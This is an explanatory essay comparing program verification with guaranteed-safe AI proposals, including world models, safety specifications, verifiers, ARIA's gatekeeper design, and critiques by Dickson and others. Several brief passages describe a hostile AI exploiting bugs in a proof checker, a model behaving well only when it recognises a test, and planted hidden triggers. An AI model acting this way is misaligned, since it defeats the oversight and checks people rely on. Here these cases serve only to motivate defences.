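# How specifying safe behaviour for general AI differs from specifying a program

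## What a program specification and an AI safety specification each state

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a written specification. Testing checks the program's output on some inputs, while a proof covers every permitted input, including those nobody thought to try. Engineers have formally verified compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries, though verified programs are still a small share of software. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers aim for something similar with AI systems, namely a quantitative mathematical guarantee that the system will not cause unacceptable harm.

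The word "specification" mostly means different things in programming and in AI safety. A program specification, at its simplest, is a statement about a program's inputs and outputs, whereas a safety specification for an AI system is a statement about what happens in the world as a result of the system's outputs. Reasoning from those outputs to their effects requires some description of the world.

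### Specifying a sorting function

A program specification usually consists of a precondition, which must hold before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must hold once it has finished. If a caller breaks the precondition, the specification places no limits on what the program may do.

A function that sorts lists of whole numbers needs only the precondition that its input is a list of whole numbers, of any length and in any order. The obvious postcondition, "the output is in increasing order", is far too weak. A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets it, since an empty list has no two elements out of order. So does a function that always returns [1, 2, 3]. One could prove that either function meets this specification.

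The attempt does not relate the output to the input, and the usual fix is to require that the output be a rearrangement (a permutation) of the input. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on verified programming, defines a correct sorting algorithm as a function whose output, for every list, is sorted and is a permutation of that list. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses the same two conditions for a less familiar algorithm. The proof of correctness then has two parts, one for each condition.

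A definition of "rearrangement" that works for all lists has to count how often each element occurs. The lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 2] contain the same elements, but neither is a rearrangement of the other. The paper on patience sort does explain the term as "the same elements occur in both lists", but only for lists without repeats.

Slips like these also occur outside textbooks. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests whether language models can write a program together with a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. The specification in one of its tasks should have required a sorted list with the duplicates removed. Instead, it required that the output be sorted, and that any element x occur in the output exactly when x occurs in the input and the output contains x once. A language model returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. Because an empty list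 contains no elements, both sides of the "exactly when" are false for every x, so the condition holds. Any sorted selection from the input without repeats would also pass, so for the input [3, 1, 3, 2] the answer [1, 3] is as acceptable as [1, 2, 3].

A specification can also be true of a program but too weak to be very useful. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) contains a program that sorts the elements at even positions of a list separately from those at odd positions. The accompanying specification states only that the output has as many elements as the input whenever the call succeeds, and does not require any sorting. A function that returned the right number of zeros would meet it, and so would a function that never succeeded.

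In all of these cases the fix is a better formula, which a competent reader can find by studying the old one for a few minutes. This is possible because everything anyone wants from a sorting function can be seen in its input and output.

### What the world has to supply

Most software cannot directly bring about what its users want. For example, passengers want a lift to come to their floor, but the program that controls the lift can only switch a motor on and off and read some sensors.

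Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two researchers in software engineering, worked out a vocabulary for this gap in the 1990s. Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, recalls that they had felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic matters better. Their framework took its mature form in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", and Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives a version of it that rests on three kinds of statement:

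- A **requirement**, R, is what people want to be true in the world, stated in terms of the world. "When someone presses the button, the lift comes to that floor" is a requirement. It does not mention the computer.
- An **environment assumption**, W, is a claim about the world that holds whatever the program does, and that must hold if meeting the specification is to satisfy the requirement.
- A **specification**, S, is a precise statement of what the system must do at its interface, meaning the events and states that the machine and the world have in common. For the lift these are the motor switch and the sensor signals.

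The three have to fit together as follows:

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ reads "together entail". If the machine behaves as S requires and the world is as W describes, then R comes true. Jackson insists that R must follow from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment. If an engineer's argument needs one more fact about brakes, that fact has to go into W, where people can see it and dispute it. (Jackson's own letter for the assumptions is E. The W, for "world", comes from a later version that he and Zave published with Carl and Elsa Gunter in 2000.)

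In Jackson's lift example, the specification relies on assumptions about the equipment, including these: if the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds; the sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it; and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. To bring the car up to a floor, the program must set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait until that floor's sensor comes on, and switch the motor off. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor and coasts 8 inches, so it stops 0.25 inches below floor level, which is close enough.

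Suppose the brakes wear and the car coasts 10 inches instead of 8. It halts 1.75 inches above the floor and someone trips. The program has still met its specification, and a proof that it does would still be valid, but a line in W is now false. Jackson separates failures like this from ordinary programming errors, and gives the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as an example of the latter.

Jackson makes two further points that matter for systems more capable than a lift. First, a requirement can be easy to formalize but impossible to meet. He imagines a customer who wants the lift to drop a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can ensure this with conventional lift equipment, because nothing at the interface indicates which passenger pressed which button. Second, W has to describe the world as it will be with the machine running in it, which is difficult when the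 machine changes people's habits.

Jackson and Zave use designations to connect a formula to real things such as brakes or passengers. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from their paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means. It must be informal because someone has to explain in ordinary words which events count as "the car halts", and any proof takes that explanation as given.

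Under this scheme, R and S are the same statement for sorting, because the requirement that the output be an ordered rearrangement of the input already describes the interface. W contains only the precondition that the input is a list of numbers. This is true when sorting is the goal itself. But if a hospital uses the same code to put patients in order of urgency, the requirement is that the sickest patient sees a doctor first, and W has to include the claim that the numbers track how sick people are.

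### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

**Guaranteed-safe AI** is the name for a family of proposals rather than a single design. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, what the members have in common is three components:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects on the world are acceptable.
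- The **verifier** is the procedure that produces or checks a proof that the system meets the safety specification relative to the world model.

The world model takes the place of W. Both are used to argue from what the system does at its interface to what happens beyond it. Dalrymple and colleagues treat an ordinary program as a special case in which the world model consists of the program's preconditions and a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do.

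Despite its name, a safety specification corresponds to Jackson's R rather than his S, because it describes effects on the world. S corresponds to the AI system's policy, the rule that determines what it does from what it observes. Dalrymple and colleagues draw much the same distinction between input-output specifications, which constrain what the system emits in response to what it receives, and input-outcome specifications, which constrain what happens as a result. An input-outcome condition has no meaning without a world model, whereas developers can check an input-output condition with only a minimal one.

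| | Sorting function | Lift controller | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **W**, assumptions about the environment | The input is a list of numbers | The motor, sensors and brakes behave as described | World model |
| **S**, behaviour at the interface | The output is an ordered rearrangement of the input | When to switch the motor on and off | The system's policy, or conditions on its outputs |
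| **R**, what people want in the world | The same as S | The car stops at the right floor | Safety specification |

The guarantee itself also looks different. The theorem about a sorting function is flat and universal: for every list, the output is right. Hardly anyone expects a theorem like that about an AI system at work in the physical world, and the usual form of the guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of harm, relative to the world model. With M for the world model, π for the policy and ε for some small number, it reads:

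P(harm | M, π) ≤ ε

To get such a bound for the lift, engineers might measure a few thousand stops and replace the model's fixed coasting distance of 8 inches with a spread of distances. If "harm" means stopping more than an inch from floor level, then given where the sensor comes on, harm occurs when the car coasts less than 7.25 inches or more than 9.25. If the model gives those distances a total probability of at most one in ten million, ε is one in ten million per stop. For a lift that makes a thousand stops a day, the bound is then one in ten thousand per day and a little under 4% per year, so the number means little without a stated period or number of uses. It also bounds the probability of harm only according to M, and doesn't include the chance that M itself is wrong.

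### Proving a statement and choosing it

A sizeable proof is too long for people to check by eye, so the verifier has to output a **certificate**, a proof object that a small trusted program can check. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so the checker can be simpler than the software that searches for the proof. That software may be huge, obscure and full of bugs, or may be an AI system that nobody has reason to trust, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. People need to trust only the checker, which may be short enough for a few experts to read in full.

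The checker is the only part of a proof search that people need to trust, but the proof also relies on things outside the search. Its **trusted base** is everything it relies on without proving. For a sorting function, that includes the two-line specification, the checker, the hardware, and usually a compiler. A guaranteed-safe AI system has all of this in its trusted base, plus the world model and the safety specification, which are likely to be far longer than two lines.

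Engineers distinguish **verification**, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from **validation**, which is checking that the specification and its assumptions match what people want and how the world is. The empty list in the vericoding benchmark passed verification, but validation would have caught it. *The engineering roles of requirements and specification*, a paper that builds on the version of the scheme with the Gunters, argues that when engineers confuse requirements with specifications, it becomes unclear what they should validate and against what.

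A specification of sorting is easy to validate. One can read the two conditions and check whether they reject wrong answers, such as the empty list or a list that has lost a duplicate. An older edition of the *Software Foundations* chapter, Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, also has a part headed "Making Sure the Specification is Right", and the current edition has an exercise in proving that one definition of "sorted" implies another, independent one. Such a proof is good evidence, since two definitions written from different angles are unlikely to contain the same mistake. But it only compares one formula with another. A person must still judge whether the formula matches what was intended, though for sorting that judgement is easy.

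Language models can now help search for proofs of formal statements and translate natural-language statements into a formal language, which is called **autoformalization**. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also discusses translation separately from proof, and the distinction is justified because the two tasks carry different risks. When proof search fails, it produces no certificate and the failure is obvious, but a failed translation may lead to a valid certificate for the wrong theorem. A translation needs **faithfulness**, meaning agreement between the formal statement and the intent behind the natural-language one. A proof checker cannot test for this because it receives only the formal side.

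### Closed programs and open environments

At one end of a range is sorting, a **closed program** whose designers can fix and list in advance its inputs, its outputs and the effects it may have. At the other end is a general-purpose AI agent working in an **open environment**, where nobody can list all the relevant objects, events and other actors in advance. Jackson, writing about ordinary business and control software, already thought that any general statement about the environment might have unlimited exceptions and special cases. He argues that computers avoid this problem only because engineers have built them with great care to behave as the manual describes.

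Much safety-critical engineering falls between ordinary programs and general AI. Jackson's list of what surrounds an avionics system includes the pilot, the airframe and engines, the control surfaces, the atmosphere, the landing gear and the runways. The list is long and has a person on it, but it can be written down, and aeronautical engineers have good equations for much of it. Cars are closer to the AI case. Their physics is at least as well understood as that of aircraft, but the road is full of other people, and even the basic terms are less clear. Jackson remarks that we may be unsure whether one car has hit another, whereas there is no such doubt about whether someone has hit a key on a keyboard. Dalrymple and colleagues class the controllers of aircraft and cars as systems with known or controllable environments. Control matters as well as knowledge because engineers can sometimes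 make an otherwise unreliable assumption true by closing a runway or fencing off a lane.

How much of the experience with verified programs still applies towards the open end of this range is a matter of dispute, and the dispute turns on five questions:

1. Can anyone specify a model of an open environment well enough for a proof to rest on it?
2. Does the cost of verified software so far predict the cost of verified AI safety?
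3. Do errors in safety specifications take the same form as errors in program specifications, such as the one that let the empty list through?
4. How can people check a safety specification against what they want?
5. What changes when language models write the specifications as well as the proofs?

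## The case that safe AI behaviour can be specified and proved

The most optimistic view is that the methods of program verification will carry over to AI, given enough help from AI itself. It rests on the fact that nobody, however intelligent, can prove a false statement from true assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, conclude that people can require a powerful AI system to prove that its actions are safe, and can then rely on the proof without having to trust the system.

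Their proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. In this approach, a program comes with a proof that it meets some specification, and the machine that receives it can check the proof before running it. Early applications concerned modest properties such as type safety, which rules out errors like treating a piece of text as a number. Tegmark and Omohundro want much stronger specifications, enforced by hardware. A graphics chip, for example, would not run any AI program that lacked a valid proof of compliance. "Provable contracts" would extend this to other machines. Secure hardware inside a drone or a DNA synthesizer would check a formal rule before each action, and further rules would govern changes to that rule.

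Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the scheme with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under the scheme, the design software would not release a design without a proof that it is safe for humans, the synthesizer would not make the DNA without one either, and the drones would not take off. Some of these rules are much harder to write than others. A rule about where a drone may fly can be written largely in coordinates, but "safe for humans" requires a model of the human body. Tegmark and Omohundro do not claim to know how to formalize "don't harm humans", and suggest starting with things that are easy to specify, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, or an AI chip that needs a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, so that a regulator could shut it down by withholding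 them.

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with fifteen others. Dalrymple (2024), one of that paper's two lead authors, sets out a programme in *Safeguarded AI* to build a working version for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The three documents are therefore not independent, but they differ about neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed systems to be mostly ordinary code, because they think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets no conditions on how developers produce the AI system, and ARIA's programme keeps a neural network but trains it to be easier to verify.

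### How much each component could guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks ways of building a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The rankings are based on how much safety each option would provide if it worked, not on how likely anyone is to make it work.

Take an AI system that balances an electricity grid by deciding every five seconds how much power each battery and power station should supply. The six levels of world model might then look like this:

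| Level | World model | For the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | Developers train the system on ten years of records and write nothing down about how the grid works |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts the grid's next state, and nobody can inspect its reasons |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, which people test against models they already have | The learned system proposes many models of the grid, and engineers check that it finds the textbook equations credible |
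| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers read every equation and every assumed failure rate |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A simplified model of a power line comes with a proof that it allows for everything that electromagnetism allows |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | "The system never orders a battery to exceed its rated power" |

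Having no world model is both the worst option (level 0) and the best (level 5). At level 0, hidden assumptions remain, whereas the proof at level 5 makes no assumptions about the world that could turn out false. But a level 5 specification can cover very little of the system's effects. The specification in the grid example restricts only what the system sends out, so it is an input-output specification, much like the one for a sorting function.

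Engineers can write models by hand for environments they know well or can control. According to the paper, this is probably not possible for systems that deal directly with human users, ecosystems or the world economy, where AI will probably produce much of the model. For instance, a language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is human-readable code that includes random events.

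The levels of safety specification run from 0 to 7:

| Level | Safety specification | For the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developers only measure how cheaply the system runs the grid |
| 1 | The verdict of a pool of human judges | Engineers watch a simulated week and say whether it looked safe |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | "Do not endanger anyone", with a language model deciding what that rules out |
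| 3 | Hand-written formulas for a few tractable properties | "The frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz" |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks to recognize some human concepts | "No line goes live while a person is touching it", where a network decides what counts as a person |
| 5 | A specification that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | AI drafts several hundred rules, and engineers read each one |
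| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety | Engineers define every way in which a power supply can harm people, including patients on ventilators at home |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | The specification also settles how to weigh a cold house against a factory's lost output |

Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications for robots, drones and medical devices. These specifications get harder to write as the setting becomes more open, but the paper points out that a property of the whole system can be easier to state than a property of one part. For example, nobody can specify a correct pedestrian detector, because nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Engineers can still specify that the car must not hit a pedestrian, because that is a statement about positions on the road.

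The verifier has eleven levels, and the lower half consists of testing. Level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee. At level 1, engineers try whatever they think of, such as a few bad storms they remember. Level 2 uses a standard set of tests, so that people can compare different suppliers' systems. At level 3, the testers write a template, such as "a power station of size x fails at time t", and a program fills in the values at random. Levels 4 and 5 are forms of fuzzing, in which a tool keeps generating inputs to search for failures. At level 4, the tool chooses each new scenario based on how the system responded to earlier ones. At level 5, it also uses the system's internal states to search for inputs that trigger new ones.

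From level 6, the tests come with a mathematical guarantee that the verifier would eventually cover every possible input if it ran for ever. A level 7 verifier has the same guarantee but starts where trouble is most likely, for example with combinations of a heatwave and a failed power line. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered at any point, so the engineers can stop after a month and know how much of the range of grid conditions they have missed. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound upper bound, meaning that the true probability of failure according to the world model is never higher than the number stated. A proof that failure is impossible also counts as level 9, with a bound of zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read and follow the proof.

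According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, strong guarantees need level 8 or above, and level 9 is enough for formal proofs because people can rely on a small checker instead of reading the proof. An ordinary proof about a sorting function also reaches level 9, so in this respect the proponents are asking for something programmers already have. The other two scales involve the world outside the program.

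### Guarantees from partial models

These proposals do not require a complete simulation of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explicitly rejects that requirement and says the right level of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. A model for keeping the grid's frequency stable can leave out what customers do with their electricity. It can also combine levels of detail, with a rigorous model of the sensors and a looser one of the people.

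The formal definition leaves room for ignorance as well as for chance. If S is the set of states of the world, A the set of actions and O the set of observations, a world model is a function

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

Here Δ(O × S) stands for probability distributions over the AI system's next observation and the world's next state, and 𝒫 means that the model returns a set of such distributions. The model gives ordinary probabilities if the set contains only one distribution, but if it contains more, the model doesn't determine which is right, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. A safety specification then gives each pair of a policy and a world model a value between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm, and the verifier computes or estimates that value.

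Returning a set of possible outcomes is particularly useful for modelling people. When a popular television programme ends, many viewers switch on their kettles at about the same time. A model could predict how many will do so, or it could just allow for any rise in demand of up to 3 gigawatts within five minutes. The proof would then have to show that the system copes with every rise in that range. The second kind of model is much easier to get right, but it makes the proof harder to find and may force the system to keep expensive reserves. A model that allows people to do anything would make most useful specifications unprovable.

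There is also a simple way to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. Suppose that it fails with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps according to the model, then it should meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this probability is 99.9% after a thousand steps but only 37% after a million. A system that acts every five seconds takes a million steps in about two months. This decline is one reason to limit how long guarantees last and to verify a system again before renewing its permission to operate. The calculation is only as accurate as ε, which is an estimate about the world that the proof cannot supply.

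Under the paper's definition, even a partial model should cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. The engineers may leave out the kettles only if nothing about kettles can affect safety except through the demand for power. Critics doubt that anyone can establish such a claim in an open environment.

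### ARIA's first design

ARIA has since changed course, but its first design shows how the components could work together. Dalrymple calls the combination a "gatekeeper", because an AI system may act in the world only after passing through it. Applied to the grid, it works as follows:

1. Grid engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the parts of the world that matter for the task. The assistants extract equations from scientific papers and data from spreadsheets and technical drawings, and suggest pieces of the model. Teams of people audit the result, since every later proof takes it as true.
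2. People and AI also write a safety specification in terms of the model. It might limit the probability that someone suffers an injury they would have escaped if the AI system had done nothing.
3. An AI system that nobody needs to trust trains a controller, which is a neural network, and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. It submits the controller together with a certificate.
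4. A small checker, which has itself been through formal verification, accepts or rejects the certificate. A rejected controller goes back for more training, and if the verifier has found a situation in which it fails, that situation becomes part of the training data.
5. An accepted controller runs the grid while monitors compare incoming data with the model, especially with the claims that the proof relied on. If the observations no longer fit, a backup controller takes over.

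A typical certificate has the form "if condition A holds at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a certain range." A and B are like the precondition and postcondition in a program's specification, but the certificate adds times and a probability.

Dalrymple lists several existing kinds of certificate that the programme's proof language should support. One of them, the barrier certificate, gives every state the grid could be in a number, much like a risk score. The score is never negative, it is at most one in a million in any starting state, and it is at least 1 in any unsafe state. Under the controller, it also never rises on average from one step to the next. Such a score has at most a one in a million chance of ever reaching 1, so the grid has at most a one in a million chance of ever entering an unsafe state. An AI system might need a very long search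 to find a score with these properties, but the checker only has to confirm the accompanying proof that the score has them.

The backup controller is necessary because some systems cannot be switched off safely. Disabling the controller of a self-driving car on a motorway, or of a power grid, would be dangerous. The backup gives up performance in exchange for guarantees that hold in a wider range of situations. On the grid, it might keep far more power in reserve than the main controller does, at great expense. Its guarantees also depend on a model, though one with weaker assumptions. The handover only helps if the monitors detect the problem early enough for the backup to act.

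Dalrymple wants the programme to build a language in which people and AI can keep adding and connecting different kinds of models, instead of deciding in advance what kinds of things the world contains, as some early AI researchers tried to do. For example, a model of an epidemic could feed a change in electricity demand into a model of the grid.

ARIA was aiming for world models at levels 2 to 4 and verifiers at levels 7 to 9 on the scales in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Verifier level 7 is below what the paper requires for strong guarantees. Dalrymple originally planned to accept only sound bounds, but later widened the programme to include estimates that converge on the right answer, as long as the method also searches for worst cases.

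The first applications were to be systems that scientists already understand in principle and that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. Besides electricity grids, Dalrymple suggests supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. The aim was to demonstrate, in at least one narrow domain, an AI system that performed better and was more robust than existing operations. Success would have shown that the method works for a large but well-understood system, not that it works for a general-purpose agent.

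### Four arguments for the analogy

Proponents borrow most directly from program verification when they argue that proofs are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker has about 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is a search problem, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but AI had already done well at similar problems in chess and Go. Dividing a proof into parts also makes the search smaller. If there are 2ⁿ candidates for a proof of length n, then a proof of length 40 has about a trillion, but two separate proofs of length 20 have only about two million between them.

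When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, the best evidence that AI could do this was that an OpenAI system had proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and a Meta system 82.6% in 2022. These results are evidence about finding proofs of statements that mathematicians had already formalized, and they tell us little about whether anyone can write the right statement about an electricity grid. The checker can be reused almost unchanged, because it works the same way whatever the theorem is about. But the author of the proof might now be trying to cheat. A hostile AI system could look for an obscure bug in the checker that no honest user would ever encounter, so Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker.

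Proponents also argue that developers can design a system to be verifiable, an idea that again comes from program verification. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, an operating-system kernel developed together with formal proofs of its properties, though this took what they call "gargantuan effort". They note that it is often better to create a program and its proof together than to write the program first.

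Applying this to AI means first turning what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, a step that program verification has never needed. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that neural networks are good at learning because small changes to their parameters change their output gradually, which lets training improve them little by little in a way that ordinary programs don't allow. But once a network has learned something, they argue, it has no special advantage in carrying it out. Another AI system could therefore work out what algorithm the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code for verification. They propose testing such tools on networks trained to imitate a known program, such as a sorting algorithm, to see whether the tools can recover that algorithm or an equivalent one. Success would be encouraging, but a language model's abilities may not have such a compact description.

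*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a reason for relying on a world model instead. The rules of chess are much simpler than a good chess player, so it may be easier to write down how an environment works than to understand a policy that succeeds in it. The paper treats this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by domain.

The argument from existing engineering relies less on program verification. Aircraft designers verify controllers against models that cover flight and almost nothing else. Cryptographers prove that a code is secure against an attacker with stated abilities, and their proofs are useful even though they do not cover a spy who reads the password over someone's shoulder. Tegmark and Omohundro take cryptography as the model for AI safety because cryptographers already assume an intelligent opponent, and they want to extend its methods from mathematical codes to physical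 devices.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs covered the software but assumed that the hardware worked as intended. The proposed remedy is to prove properties of the chips and sensors as well, so that attackers have fewer assumptions to exploit.

The same paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that explicit models and safety margins help, but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge engineers achieved most of the improvement without machine-checked proofs. The AI proposals are new in trying to combine these methods with formal proof, and in doing so for systems whose surroundings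 include people who react to them.

The last argument is that testing cannot cover everything a highly capable system might do. This was always the main reason to prove things about programs. Dalrymple applies the point to language models, which developers evaluate on a finite set of prompts. Users can write other prompts, and they can build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which multiplies the untested situations. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

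Testing can provide an estimate of how often a system fails, but the estimate depends on assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene, it probably fails less than once per million miles, and we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times per million miles. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, this holds only while conditions on the road stay as they were during the test. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

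Two further difficulties have no real counterpart in ordinary software. An AI system might behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Someone may also have planted a hidden trigger in the system which, for cryptographic reasons, is practically impossible to find without knowing what it is. A proof about every input would cover both cases, provided that the world model and the specification are right.

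Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful malicious AI may well find. For a fully described computer with finitely many states, any such property does have either a proof or a counterexample, but the shortest proof might be far too long for anyone to find. When the axioms describe the outside world incompletely, the counterexample might be a situation that they permit but that cannot arise. So the lack of a proof doesn't show that a system is dangerous, although it leaves people without a guarantee.

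*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote, makes a more modest claim. It recommends a mix of methods, including tests that need few resources for the near term, and argues that verified sensors or a provably reliable off switch would be useful even if the more ambitious proposals fail.

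## The case that program verification is the wrong model for AI safety

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI accept that formal verification works on software, but argue that this is little evidence that it will work on systems that act in the physical world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about how an AI system behaves in the physical world, and that at best people may get guarantees about rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a briefer case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and says he quite likes formal verification but thinks many papers overclaim for it.

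Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, addressed the objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the approach deserves serious investment and that no critique so far has shown otherwise, but she does not claim that it will definitely succeed. Omohundro, another proponent, answered both critics in online comments.

### Proofs about symbols

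Dickson's basic objection is that a proof concerns symbols, not the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed and not fail because of bugs, but no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would not fail because of a short circuit. In Jackson's terms, the proof covered S, while the parachute, the Martian atmosphere and the transistors all belonged to W.

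Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but replies that a model can be inexact and still be true. The grid model that allows for any rise in demand of up to 3 gigawatts is an example. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows for everything that can happen and probably for some things that can't.

She also argues that a model can often leave out the fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which Ammann says was good enough to beat most human players. But as she points out, nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from the rubber. The robot is therefore good evidence that simple models can be useful, and no evidence that anyone can show them to be sound. (Whether engineers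 can put a reliable number on a model's error is a question for later.)

This objection also applies to ordinary software, but less strongly. A proof about a sorting function assumes that the processor works, and processors occasionally fail. But as Jackson observed, engineers build computers to behave as the manual describes, and they have no such control over the Martian atmosphere.

Dickson also asks how we can know that a real machine matches the one the proof describes, without manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system. A digital signature can show that the software is the same file that someone verified, but not that the chip's wiring matches its design. Ammann agrees that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. A verified operating-system kernel has the same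 problem, so this is no reason to think that AI is different.

### The appeal to known physics

According to Dickson, physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could start. Omohundro disagrees about physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. These theories may fail near black holes, in the early universe, or at energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts, but a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts.

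Even if Carroll is right, knowing the laws does not give anyone a usable model of a city or a cell. The same laws hold whether or not a city has a traffic jam, so a model also needs to describe where everything is. Then someone has to do the calculation. A participant in the online discussion who defended Carroll's claim estimated that direct calculation from the theory of quarks can currently handle about two protons or neutrons, while a single oxygen nucleus has 16.

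Scientists get much further by approximating, but each approximation suits a particular job. Those that work for optical fibres don't help with friction. Scientists usually find out which ones work by experiment, so most of what they know about cells comes from studying cells. Another participant pointed out that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the kinds of ice that form under high pressure. Quantum field theory also has no term for "pedestrian" or "injury", so a person would have to add those.

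Omohundro does not propose to simulate anything from quarks upwards. He notes that we can sometimes prove things about a system without simulating it, and gives the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, then with no friction the energy

½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. So if the energy is at most E, the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. For a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 1 joule, that distance is 10 centimetres. The limit holds for ever, and nobody needs to know where the weight started.

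Similar reasoning gives an upper limit on how far a drone can fly on one battery. It is far less useful when a system affects the world through information, because sending a message that calms a crowd takes about as much energy as sending one that starts a panic.

His better argument is that engineers already have reliable models that don't describe matter at the level of quarks. The world has about five million bridges, and failures are rare enough to make the news. Engineers could write their design rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and an AI system that designed a bridge would then have to prove that its design follows them.

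It seems feasible to prove that a bridge design follows engineering rules, but the proof would not show that the rules make bridges safe. People trust the rules because engineers have spent well over a century watching which bridges fall down. No comparable rules exist for general-purpose AI agents, and developing them the same way would mean letting a fair number of agents fail.

### Initial conditions and short horizons

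Dickson argues that even if the rules were available, a prover would still need detailed and complete data about the initial state of the relevant parts of the world. Ammann replies that this is true only if we want exact predictions. Knowing roughly where a quantity starts is often enough to show that it will stay below some limit, as with the weight on the spring.

Whether a rough starting point is enough depends on whether the system makes small errors grow or shrink. If an object's position is known to within a millimetre and the uncertainty doubles every second, the uncertainty is about a metre after ten seconds and about a kilometre after twenty. A sound model would have to include that whole range, so it would soon rule out almost nothing. If friction or a controller makes errors shrink instead, the guarantee can last much longer. Ammann accepts this limit and thinks the approach is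 best suited to fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate.

For a sorting function the difficulty doesn't arise, because the initial state is the input and the program reads it exactly.

Ammann partly grants Dickson's claim that guarantees will cover only short periods. She says that how long guarantees can last is an open question, but that short ones can be enough. Her example is a design called black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a cautious backup, as ARIA's design did. The verifier only has to show, at each moment, that the system will stay in states from which the cautious controller could still rescue it, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. It needs to check only two steps ahead, and if the second step would take the system out of those states, the cautious controller takes over after the first.

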